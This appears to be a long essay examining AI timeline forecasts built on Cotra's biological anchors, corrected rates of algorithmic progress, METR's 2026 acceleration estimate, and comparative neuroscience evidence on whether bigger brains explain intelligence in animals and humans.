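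Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown examined six image-recognition programs. The best program of 2019 needed 44 times less training computation than one from 2012 to reach the same accuracy, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra suspected that this rate overstated progress towards transformative AI, since many researchers had worked directly on that one well-defined test. She therefore assumed that the requirement would halve more slowly, about every two and a half years.

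According to Alexander, later research showed that the measured rate can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements in image recognition, but many remained to be found in the most advanced AI. Cotra's adjustment therefore went in the wrong direction. But the adjustment wasn't the whole problem, because even the unadjusted rate is only about 1.7-fold a year, which would have closed the gap in the worked example in about 16 years.

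When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, the median moved to 2030. Alexander points out that this matches what many people now expect. Those people have seen the same progress, so their forecasts do little to confirm the date. The growth rates are better evidence because they are at least partly measurements.

Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher at Apollo Research, had identified the weakness much earlier. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he reran Cotra's model with different inputs and favoured a median of 2030 or earlier for human-level AI. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for some of its most important inputs, including the rate of algorithmic progress. Using ranges instead would have given more probability to early dates.

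Alexander is less convincing on horizon lengths. He considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. He confuses METR's time horizon, the length of a task, with Cotra's horizon length, the wait for feedback in training. A network trained on next-word prediction has a very short horizon in Cotra's sense, even if it can then do a task that takes a programmer twelve hours. If anything, its success suggests that machines can learn long tasks mainly from training with quick feedback. The comparison is imperfect because recent models also train by trial and error on longer problems.

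### A 2026 training run in 2020 terms

Cotra's anchors assume 2020 algorithms, so comparing them with a 2026 model requires a conversion. The conversion can start from a figure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP to train. This figure includes both the initial training on large amounts of text and the later stages. Public estimates had usually been too high.

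Some of the largest models may have used more than 10^26, but that is a reasonable round number for a leading model of 2026. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that Kaplan's wording allows for a higher figure, and he suspects that Anthropic's strongest models did use more.

If algorithms improve threefold a year, six years of progress mean that such a model would have needed 3^6, or 729, times as many operations with 2020 algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on a single scale of ability, so that researchers can compare models that were never given the same test. That method gives a yearly gain of about sixfold. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* discusses gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

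| Yearly gain from algorithms | Gain over six years | 10^26 FLOP in 2020 terms | Position among the anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 729 | 7 × 10^28 | Above lifetime, below short horizon |
| 6-fold | 47,000 | 5 × 10^30 | Just below short horizon |
| 16-fold | 17 million | 2 × 10^33 | Just below genome |
| 60-fold | 47 billion | 5 × 10^36 | Between medium and long horizon |

The two highest rates probably don't belong in this calculation, because they measure how quickly later developers match an earlier model's abilities with less computation. One respondent objects that the result depends heavily on models such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used enormous amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods. Matching an inefficient model with less computation is weak evidence of how fast the best methods are improving.

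If algorithms bring three- to sixfold gains, a leading model of 2026 is past the lifetime anchor's median but below the short-horizon anchor's. It is four to six orders of magnitude short of the medium-horizon anchor's. Cotra's reasoning about affordable training runs now applies to these higher levels too. Companies have used the equivalent of 10^28 FLOP or more, and the resulting models have not yet had an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so the lifetime anchor looks less likely than it did in 2020. The evidence against the short-horizon anchor is much weaker. With the same gains from algorithms and 3.6-fold growth in physical computation, a training run should reach the short-horizon median between early 2027 and early 2029.

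The conversion applies a single multiplier for algorithmic progress at every scale, but the savings vary with scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes how the switch around 2017 from older networks to the transformer, the design behind modern language models, saved more the more computation developers used. A measurement from a small experiment can therefore greatly understate the saving for a large model. The figure of 7 × 10^28 describes a training run with 2020 methods that nobody has attempted, and those methods might not have produced a comparable model however much computation developers used.

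Some of the gain also comes from better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as any reduction in the training computation needed for a given ability, whether from algorithms or data, and calls "algorithmic progress" a misleading name for it. Gains on tests may also not carry over to the work that transformative AI would have to do. Cotra originally chose a low rate for this reason, which the success of language models has weakened but not disproved.

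Kaplan's figure supports the view that Cotra's error was about algorithms. Growth from 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020 to 10^26 in 2026 is about 2.6-fold a year, slightly less than the growth in physical computation that Cotra's forecast implies. So if these Claude models are typical of the frontier, more hardware did not put companies ahead of her forecast. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, although he still regards computation as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

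### The pace at the end of 2026

Even corrected growth rates may be out of date. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3, and guesses that AI's contribution to research accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

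In February 2026 Alexander wrote that the feedback Davidson had added to Cotra's model had barely begun. METR's estimate suggests that it is now well under way at one company. At the rates in the worked example, a model equivalent to 7 × 10^28 FLOP is about five and a half years from the median of the medium-horizon anchor. If METR's result for well-specified tasks also holds for effective compute, doubling the pace would cut that to less than three years.

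Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts within days in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its AI 2027 scenario. They calculate that, if METR is right, AI is speeding up research by an amount that the scenario did not reach until five months later. Unless developers deliberately slow down, all of them now expect that sometime in 2027 a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the best human team working without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress of the group, had previously given that a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029.

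The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation of the same data in a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced "reasoning" models, which learn by trial and error to work through problems at length. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by a similar amount in late 2025. Nobody attributed the first change to help from AI systems, which were not yet good enough, so the second may just have come from Anthropic adopting the same improvement in training later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also found that the best score on its index of capabilities had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, which roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models.

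Anthropic is now moving faster under either explanation. If AI assistance caused the change, better models should keep making research faster, as in Davidson's version of the forecast. A better training method could instead raise the rate once and leave it there.

### A dispute about method

Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. Moravec had used estimates of the brain's computing power in the 1980s to predict human-level AI by about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that a brain and an AI program use computation in such different ways that measuring one is almost no help in estimating the other. He also expected progress to depend on new ideas that nobody could represent as a steady gain in efficiency. Alexander compares this with aviation, where more money would not have produced an aeroplane in 1900, though people could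 build one in 1920.

Yudkowsky can argue for earlier dates without knowing what the new idea will be. If existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would look for better ones and probably find them first. So AI would come sooner than Cotra's median either because existing methods worked faster than she expected or because something replaced them. Alexander thinks existing methods worked faster. If so, Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's median was too late, but he had not shown that the progress of existing methods was unpredictable.

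Holden Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) argued that most of Yudkowsky's criticism targeted assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made about how people would develop transformative AI. Her report also did not claim that AI would arrive in the year enough computation became affordable. Karnofsky accepted most of the specific weaknesses that critics had found, but valued the anchors for bounding AI timelines. If nobody can defend the claim that transformative AI requires much more computation than evolution used, a forecaster has a reason to doubt that it is centuries away, even without knowing which anchor is right.

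This defence works better for FLOP than for years, because the evolution anchor can be a sound upper bound on computation and still produce a date that is wrong by well over a decade. By the formula from the worked example, a requirement of 10^41 FLOP comes within reach after about 31 years at Cotra's growth rate and after 17 years at the corrected rate.

nostalgebraist had made a related criticism of Cotra's report, which Alexander summarises. In nostalgebraist's view, the model was mostly a wrapper for the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computation, would continue. If it does, computers will eventually be able to do almost anything, including repeating evolution. Alexander did not find this persuasive, since Cotra still had to work out how soon "eventually" would be. But nostalgebraist had added, almost in passing, that Cotra's estimate of algorithmic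 progress rested on very little research. Alexander concedes the general point that a long and complicated model can depend on one or two numbers that its author has mostly guessed.

A critic who answered Alexander on LessWrong in February 2026 thought Alexander had conceded too little. Rough estimates work when each step is likely to be only slightly wrong. If five quantities are each uncertain by a factor of two, their errors partly cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. But nobody knows whether the number of operations ancient worms performed has anything to do with how much computation it takes to train an AI, so the error in that step has no obvious limit. Averaging several anchors doesn't help unless at least some of them measure the right thing.

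The critic was particularly unimpressed by Alexander's remark that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Suppose an economist forecasts 2.5 per cent growth, but gives a 10 per cent chance to the Second Coming ending the economy and another 10 per cent to aliens making everyone unimaginably rich. Removing both possibilities might not change the median, but a prime minister would still have good reason to distrust the rest of the forecast. This is a fair objection to treating the median's stability as evidence that the method works. It is less fair to the evolution anchor, because Cotra included it as the compute needed for an inefficient search and gave it a weight of only 10 per cent.

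They also disagree about whether a change of the kind Yudkowsky expected has already occurred. The critic points to test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on an answer. GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Cotra's model counts only training compute, so it would miss progress that comes from letting models think for longer. One respondent replied that longer thinking yielded roughly two years of progress at little cost but can't replace larger training runs, because long periods of thinking soon cost more than hiring people. Alexander also considers test-time compute a real change, but too small to matter much to a forecast that covers a dozen orders of magnitude.

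### How much the biology mattered

The formula from the worked example can be applied to every anchor, again starting from GPT-3 in 2020 and keeping growth constant:

| Anchor | Year reached at 3.6-fold growth | Year reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2028 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2027 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2046 | 2034 |
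| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

At the faster growth rate, biological anchors that differ by thirteen orders of magnitude give dates thirteen years apart. The four middle anchors, which have three quarters of the total weight, give dates within about seven years of each other. Correcting the growth rate moves the medium-horizon date by nine years, as much as making that anchor nearly five orders of magnitude larger would at Cotra's original rate.

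Keeping Cotra's anchors and changing only the other inputs to her model has produced very different dates. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes one such test, in which the organisers of a forecasting tournament asked superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, about hardware prices, spending and algorithms. Their answers differed substantially from Cotra's, and so did the dates her model produced from them.

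Alexander adds that keeping only the human-brain anchor with horizons of hours to days would hardly change the model's results. The evolution, genome and lifetime anchors therefore contributed little to the median. It depends mostly on one biological quantity, the brain's estimated computing power, combined with data on how neural networks learn and a guess about horizon length.

Basing the network's size on the brain could also mislead a forecaster. In Cotra's formula, the data a network needs grows more slowly than its size. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla result showed that developers could get better models from the same computation by using smaller networks and more data, and that the best amount of data grows in direct proportion to the network's size. One commenter on Cotra's 2022 update puts that amount at about 30 word-fragments per parameter. At that ratio, a network with her 3 × 10^14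 parameters would need about 10^16 data points, some fifteen times her central estimate.

In Cotra's framework, the Chinchilla result, a way to train networks with less compute, raised the estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI. Several readers found this absurd, since developers could keep using the old method. The result makes sense only if a transformative model has to be about as large as a brain and trained in the most efficient way for its size. If a model only has to reach a certain level of ability, Chinchilla should bring the date forward, because a smaller network trained on more data might reach that level. Brains may be larger than necessary for what they do, since an animal can't easily get more data except by living longer.

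Later forecasters have largely replaced the biological estimates with measurements of AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) still estimates how much effective compute a particular ability requires and when developers will have it, but it bases the requirement on METR's time horizons, how much AI speeds up programmers, or AI companies' revenue. These measures have problems too. For example, nobody knows what time horizon would allow a company to do without human programmers, or whether any finite one would. But they at least come from the systems whose progress is being forecast. Someone forecasting human-level AI in 2020 couldn't use such measures, because the models of the time could barely write a program.

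The choice of anchor would matter much more if growth slowed. To reach the evolution anchor in 2037, companies would need a single training run of about 10^33 physical FLOP, with better algorithms supplying the rest. At the 10^17 FLOP per dollar that Cotra used for 2020, that run would cost $10^16, roughly ninety times the world's annual economic output. Even if chips became ten thousand times cheaper, it would cost a trillion dollars. If spending stopped growing and hardware stopped improving once training reached the medium-horizon anchor, it would take another seven years to reach the long-horizon anchor with algorithms improving threefold a year. At Cotra's original rate of 1.3-fold a year, it would take 31.

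## Judging whether bigger brains explain intelligence

Cotra used the human brain only as a guide to how large a machine might have to be. Many people who expect AI to keep improving just by getting larger go further. They argue that a human brain is a monkey's brain with more neurons, so evolution produced human intelligence by enlarging an existing design. If so, engineers might need little more than larger artificial networks.

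The brain-size explanation works only if the human brain follows the same plan as other primate brains and the extra neurons make people cleverer. The evidence for a shared plan is good, but it is much harder to show that the extra neurons account for the difference in intelligence.

### Counting the neurons

Most of the anatomical evidence comes from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel. When she started, the usual figures for the human brain were 100 billion neurons and ten to fifty times as many glial cells, but she could find no study behind either. Counting cells in thin slices of brain is difficult because some regions are far denser than others. In 2005 she and Roberto Lent published a method that evens out these differences in density before the cells are counted.

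Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, describe how they count the neurons in a piece of brain. They weigh the piece and grind it up in detergent until the cells break apart and release their nuclei, which they stain with a glowing dye. They shake the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, count the nuclei in a sample of a ten-thousandth of a millilitre or less, and scale the count up to the full volume. They then use an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of neurons, to find what fraction of the cells were neurons.

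Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) reports that the human brain has 86 billion neurons and 85 billion other cells, as expected for any primate with a brain that size. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, interviewed her in *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size* (2014).

Her comparison rests on how heavy brains become as they gain neurons. If M is a brain's mass and N its number of neurons, then within a group of related species:

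M = c × N^a

Herculano-Houzel found that the exponent a is about 1.5 in rodents and about 1 in primates. Ten times as many neurons make a rodent's brain about 35 times heavier, but a primate's only 10 or 11 times heavier, because rodents with more neurons also have bigger ones, which is mostly not true of primates. A rodent with a brain as heavy as ours, 1.5 kilograms, would have about 12 billion neurons. To have our 86 billion, it would need a brain of roughly 30 kilograms.

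Later counts have narrowed the gap between primates and other mammals. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues give exponents of 1.13 for primates and 1.29 for other mammals, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is about 13 times heavier in primates and 20 times heavier in other mammals. The difference is still large in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of the brain that is heavily involved in perception, planning and language. A cortex with ten times as many neurons is about 12 times heavier in primates and 38 times heavier in other mammals.

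Counting neurons also avoids a problem with an older measure, which compares an animal's brain weight with the usual brain weight for an animal of its size. Humans rank first by that measure, with brains about seven times as heavy as those of typical mammals of our weight. But it ranks capuchin monkeys above gorillas, although gorillas do better on tests of cognition.

The widely cited figure of 86 billion neurons is uncertain because it comes from the brains of only four men. Goriely (2024, *Eighty-six billion and counting*) reconstructs the four counts, which range from 79 to 95 billion, and calculates that the true average for men could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. Another laboratory used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion. Nobody knows whether sex, age or laboratory technique accounts for the difference. The two lightest of the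 women's brains had the most neurons.

Errors of this size matter little when comparing people with apes. Even 61 billion neurons, the bottom of Goriely's range for the women's average, is nearly double the 33 billion that Herculano-Houzel estimates for a gorilla. But the errors make it harder to say that humans have exactly the number of neurons expected of a primate.

### Elephants, whales and crows

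*The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in one African elephant's brain, three times the human average. This contradicted Herculano-Houzel's prediction that humans would have more neurons than any other animal. But 251 billion of the elephant's neurons were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement.

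| Species | Brain mass | All neurons | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Gorilla (estimate) | 0.5 kg | 33 billion | about 8 billion |

The team concluded that human abilities go with a large number of neurons in the cortex. But it had set out to test whether the number in the cortex and cerebellum combined mattered, and elephants have far more of those than humans do. A hypothesis revised to fit the elephant deserves less credit for fitting it. The researchers do have a separate reason to exclude the cerebellum. Most mammals have about four neurons there for each one in the cortex, while the elephant has 45, and the extra ones may be used for its trunk or its very low-pitched calls. But if only the cortex matters, the often-cited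 total of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is mostly irrelevant, because about four fifths of them are in the cerebellum.

Whales were a fairer test. Herculano-Houzel's group had used neuron counts from artiodactyls, the hoofed land mammals most closely related to whales, to predict that even the largest whale brains would have no more than a few billion cortical neurons. Researchers who counted cells in slices had reported far more: 12.8 billion for the minke whale and, in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, an average of 37.2 billion for the long-finned pilot whale, nearly twice their figure for humans. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues then ground up half a minke whale's brain and estimated that the whole cortex had 3.2 billion neurons, almost exactly what the formula for non-primate mammals gives.

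That result supported the hypothesis, but it came from half the brain of one whale. The pilot whale estimate came from ten animals, each with at least 29 billion cortical neurons. If a recount confirms it, humans do not have the most cortical neurons, and the simplest version of the argument from brain size fails.

Birds present a different difficulty because their brains are tiny but densely packed with neurons. *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* reports that parrots and songbirds, the group that includes crows, have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. A larger share of those neurons is also in the pallium, the region that corresponds to our cortex. According to *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*, parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each one in the cerebellum,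 compared with 0.98 in songbirds and 0.26 in mammals. Some crows and parrots therefore have as many neurons in the pallium as some monkeys have in the cortex.

### A test of 36 species

Researchers can't use neuron counts to explain intelligence until they measure what the animals can do. *Bird brains* (Chappell, 2016) points out that measuring ability has troubled the field for as long as choosing a brain measure has. The largest attempt, *The evolution of self-control* (MacLean et al., 2014), covered 567 animals from 36 species, 23 of them primates.

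The researchers used two tasks in which the obvious move is a mistake. In the cylinder task, an animal learns to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at either end. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal fails if it reaches straight for the food and bumps into the wall instead of going round to an end. In the A-not-B task, the animal gets used to finding food under container A, then watches someone move the food to container B. It fails if it goes back to A.

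Absolute brain volume predicted performance best. Brain size relative to body weight had no significant effect across all the species, though it had some effect among primates. Animals with more varied diets also tended to do better, while social group size made little difference.

Only seven of the species were birds, and none belonged to the genus of crows and ravens. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, gave the cylinder task to 25 of these birds. Some of their results appear here beside MacLean's:

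| Species | Brain volume (cm³) | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 368 | 100% |
| Raven | 14.5 | 100% |
| Jackdaw | 5.2 | 97% |
| Capuchin monkey | 67 | 96% |
| Coyote | 85 | 95% |
| Gorilla | 490 | 94% |
| New Caledonian crow | 7.3 | 92% |
| Rhesus macaque | 89 | 80% |
| Dog | 87 | 79% |

Jackdaws scored higher than gorillas, though their brains are less than a ninetieth of the size. Coyotes and dogs scored very differently despite having brains of almost equal size. Among birds, however, species with larger brains did better, so brain size may be a fair guide to performance among related species but a poor one between distant groups.

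Dense packing explains part of the birds' success. If a raven has twice as many neurons as a primate with a brain that small, it has about 2 billion, compared with an estimated 28 billion for a chimpanzee. On that estimate, a chimpanzee's brain has twenty-five times the volume of a raven's but only thirteen times the neurons. Counting only neurons in the raven's pallium and the chimpanzee's cortex reduces the difference to perhaps sixfold, which is still large for two species with the same score. But both got full marks, so the test can't show which is cleverer. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found a similar match on a wider set of problems.

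Critics have also questioned what the tasks measure. Four of MacLean's bird species improved over the ten cylinder trials, so they may have failed at first because they knew too little about transparent objects. Kabadayi's birds had lived with transparent objects since they were young. MacLean's team gave each animal only one trial of the A-not-B task, and New Caledonian crows do better at it after being trained to follow human hands. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, doubts that the results show how self-control evolved. Self-control usually means giving up a small reward now for a better one later, and neither task offered that choice. Parrots are good at waiting for a better reward, and *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* raises the possibility that the cylinder task measures such abilities badly.

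A reanalysis, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, found that only monkeys and apes, as a group, did better than chance on the A-not-B task. It concludes that this kind of self-control is unique to them and that brain size predicts it only among them. But the other groups contained so few species that their failure to beat chance proves little. On the cylinder task, MacLean's team did find an effect of brain size outside the primates.

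Other evidence is just as mixed. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* cites a survey in which bird species with more neurons in the pallium invented new behaviours more often. But *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* argues that even among primates, the most studied group, it remains unclear whether the raw number of neurons contributes much to cognitive performance.

### An objection to comparing species at all

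Barton and Barrett, in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025), dispute the assumption behind all of these studies that species have different amounts of the same thing. They argue that an animal's way of thinking grows out of how it senses and moves, so planning or self-control is not a general capacity independent of the body. On their view, researchers who try to correct for differences in eyes and hands discard part of what they want to study.

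Experimenters performed sleight-of-hand tricks for three species of monkey, and how well each species predicted the outcome depended on whether it had opposable thumbs. Human babies who fail the A-not-B task can pass it if someone stands them up or puts weights on their arms. If posture or arm weights can change the result, the task measures more than what the baby understands, and it is hard to know what a lemur's score on it means.

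Barton and Barrett compare the search for the best brain measure to an argument over whether an engine's volume or its number of cylinders best describes how it works. Either may predict acceleration without explaining much about engines. They add that intelligence is a harder case than acceleration because nobody can measure it directly.

A forecaster may care more about what a brain can do than about how it works, so a reliable correlation between brain size and abilities people find useful would be worth having even without a theory of what intelligence is. The objection is most damaging to comparisons between an octopus and an ape, and less so to comparisons between a chimpanzee and a person, who have similar eyes and hands. But there are too few living great ape species to separate the effect of brain size from their other differences.

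### Two things called scaling

In machine learning, a neural scaling law describes how a network's errors fall as it gets more parameters, data or training computation. These laws have less in common with the brain studies than the shared word "scaling" suggests.

| | Herculano-Houzel's rules | MacLean's comparison | Neural scaling laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal axis | Number of neurons | Brain volume | Parameters, data or computation |
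| Vertical axis | Brain mass | Correct responses | Errors on new data |
| Each point | A species | A species | A trained network |
| What else varies | Body, senses, ancestry | The same, plus diet, lifespan and experience | As little as researchers can manage |

Herculano-Houzel's exponents describe how much brain tissue it takes to hold a given number of neurons. Her graphs don't measure ability, so they can't be used to estimate how much cleverer an animal becomes with more neurons. MacLean's comparison does include ability, but it relies on observations of existing species. Researchers find neural scaling laws by experiment, training networks of the same design at several sizes on the same kind of data. If the larger networks make fewer errors, size is very likely the reason.

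The closest thing to such an experiment in animals used guppies. Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019) examined lines of fish that breeders had selected for large or small brains (*Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*). The lines differed by more than 15 per cent in relative brain mass, and the larger-brained fish had correspondingly more neurons. Earlier experiments had found differences in cognition between the lines. A similar search in laboratory mice found no advantage for animals with more neurons. In people, the effect seems to be moderate and to differ between the sexes.

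Human neuron counts also suggest that the number of neurons alone doesn't determine intelligence. Herculano-Houzel estimates from skull size that *Homo erectus*, an extinct relative of ours, had 62 billion neurons. One of the five elderly women in Goriely's comparison had the same count, and none of the five had any cognitive impairment. The estimate for *Homo erectus* is rough and the women's counts may be too low, but it would be odd to conclude that she and *Homo erectus* had similar minds.

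Species that differ in brain size also differ in other ways. Larger primates tend to live longer and have more time to learn. As the primate cortex gains neurons, the number that send fibres to distant regions grows only as N^0.84, where N is the total number of neurons, so a cortex with ten times as many neurons has about seven times as many long-distance ones. The human brain also did not grow evenly. Barton and Barrett cite a comparison in which the macaque's primary visual area, where the cortex first receives signals from the eyes, is 51 per cent as large as ours, while the visual areas further along are only 14 per cent as large. Single neurons differ too, and *Of mice and men* attributes differences between human and mouse networks to the shape of the branches that receive signals.

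Genes make it even harder to isolate the effect of size. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage* proposes that extra copies of a stretch of protein called DUF1220 drove the growth of the brain in monkeys, apes and especially humans. If the copies only add neurons, this fits the argument that bigger brains explain intelligence. But if they also change how neurons connect, a comparison of humans with chimpanzees would wrongly attribute the effects of those changes to size.

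People who expect larger networks to be enough still have a reasonable case. Neuroscientists have looked hard for something special in the human brain, and much of what once seemed special has turned out to be ordinary for a primate. Human intelligence is therefore less likely to depend on a radically new mechanism that engineers have yet to discover, although counting cells would not reveal new wiring.

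The analogy between larger brains and larger networks fits the numbers poorly. A person has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee. Developers have tripled the size of their networks many times, and no single tripling has made a difference like the one between a chimpanzee and a person. Either brains gain far more from growth than artificial networks do, or much of the difference came from something besides the number of neurons. Measurements of networks are a better guide to what a larger network will do than comparisons between apes and people. Those measurements suggest that growth helps a good deal, though Kaplan attributes most of the recent progress to better algorithms.

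### Why bees and mice are not general planners

Small animals provide an argument in the opposite direction. If a modest brain could learn to make long-term plans about anything from one lifetime of experience, evolution could easily have turned bees and mice into general planners, but it didn't. Engineers seldom beat evolution by a wide margin, so according to this argument, general planning probably requires a lot of computation, and training it will take far more than a single human childhood does.

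The obvious reply is that brains need a lot of energy. Herculano-Houzel found that rodent and primate brains both use about 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons. The human brain uses 516 kilocalories a day, a quarter of the body's total, and she suggests that our ancestors could get enough energy for this only because they cooked their food. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, which use less than half a kilocalorie of the dozen or so it eats each day. With ten times as many neurons, its brain would use a third of the energy in its food. By the rodent scaling rule, that brain would also weigh 14 grams, about half as much as the mouse.

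But this only explains why mice don't have bigger brains, when the argument is about why they don't plan with the brains they have. Anyone who answers that planning would take more neurons has conceded that it isn't easy to add. A better answer is that a mouse's neurons are already in use. Planning would have to displace some of the mouse's smell, balance or fear of owls, and add more to its fitness than what was lost.

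Planning far ahead would rarely help small animals, because they die young. A worker bee in summer lives about six weeks, and few wild mice survive a year, so a plan for next spring is useless to either, and neither has long to learn how to plan. They also have almost nobody to learn from. Much of what a person plans with, from calendars to crop rotation, was invented by other people, and a mouse born with a talent for planning would have to invent it all within its own short life.

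Short lives also weaken the argument because they limit how much computation an animal's brain can perform. If a mouse's neurons do as much computation as ours, its brain runs at about 8 × 10^11 FLOP/s and performs less than 3 × 10^19 FLOP in a year. A bee's brain performs about 4 × 10^16 FLOP in its lifetime. Training GPT-3 took about 10,000 times as much computation as the mouse's yearly total, and Cotra's lifetime anchor, before her adjustments, is 10^24 FLOP, or some 30,000 times that total. The failure of mice and bees to become general planners is evidence that about 3 × 10^19 FLOP is not enough for general planning, but it is very weak evidence about what 10^24 FLOP can achieve.

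Larger animals are a better test than bees of whether lifetime computation explains intelligence. Elephants live for decades and can easily get enough food to support 257 billion neurons. On the same assumption, a gorilla's brain performs about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 32 years, and a person's performs less than three times as many. Neither a short life nor a tiny brain explains why gorillas don't plan as people do. If the difference in computation is the reason, brains improve with size far more steeply than artificial networks have. Otherwise, a lifetime of computation isn't enough by itself, and human intelligence also depends on how evolution prepared the brain to learn and on what it had to learn from.

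## Reading the speed of the last step from apes to humans

The last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees probably used simple tools, as chimpanzees do when they fish for termites with stems. In the 6 or 7 million years since then, hominin brains roughly tripled in size and humans flew to the Moon, while chimpanzee tools remained simple. Some forecasters conclude that AI could also progress from ape-level to human-level ability quickly and with little warning. If so, the fact that an AI is unimpressive is weak evidence that human-level AI is far away.

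### One per cent of the time

Time is a poor measure of how much work evolution did in the step from ape to human, and other measures give very different estimates. The human line's 7 million years are only about 1 per cent of the history of neurons, but that doesn't mean the step took about 1 per cent of the work, or that engineers who could build an ape's mind would be 99 per cent of the way to ours.

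The step from apes to humans took a tiny share of evolution's computation. If 100,000 hominins had been alive at any given time, each with a brain as powerful as a modern human's, they would have performed about 2 × 10^34 FLOP in seven million years. That is about one five-millionth of the 10^41 FLOP Cotra estimates for all of evolution.

The last step from apes to humans could be a very large share of brain evolution if measured by selection rather than years. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, considers the possibility that selection on brains has been a thousand times stronger since *Homo erectus*, because brains matter more in a contest between two hominins than between two scorpions. At that intensity, 1.8 million years would equal 1.8 billion years of ordinary selection, three times the whole history of nervous systems.

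In AI development, the last step could be quick and still use more computation than everything before it. If training runs use four times as much computation each year, the last 1 per cent of a sixty-year effort, about seven months, accounts for more than half of the total.

### Why Yudkowsky expects no slowdown

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued, mostly in late 2008, about whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it would soon overpower everyone else. Yudkowsky thought human evolution made this more plausible. He guessed that one improvement in the hominin brain had led to another, from better models of other individuals to better models of oneself, then to language, politics and selection for outwitting rivals. This cascade never started in chimpanzees. He admitted that we can't learn from fossils what happened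 in what order.

In his later paper, Yudkowsky asks how much extra ability hominins gained from larger brains and how much from better algorithms, the methods a brain uses to process information. He says that human brains are four times the size of chimpanzees', which is a little above most estimates. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly. He argues that if enlarging an ape's brain were enough to make a human, the change would have taken much less time than it did, so most of the difference must lie in the algorithms.

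Yudkowsky then uses the brain's energy consumption to argue that better algorithms made larger brains more worthwhile. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20, and extra thinking brought little benefit, selection would keep the saving and the brain would shrink. Hominin brains grew instead, so he infers that additional brain tissue had become more valuable. Similarly, when lamps become more efficient, people may buy so much more light that they spend more on it in total.

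But brains can also evolve to be larger because more energy becomes available. If cooking gave hominins more calories, as Herculano-Houzel suggests, they could have supported larger brains without any improvement in the brain's algorithms.

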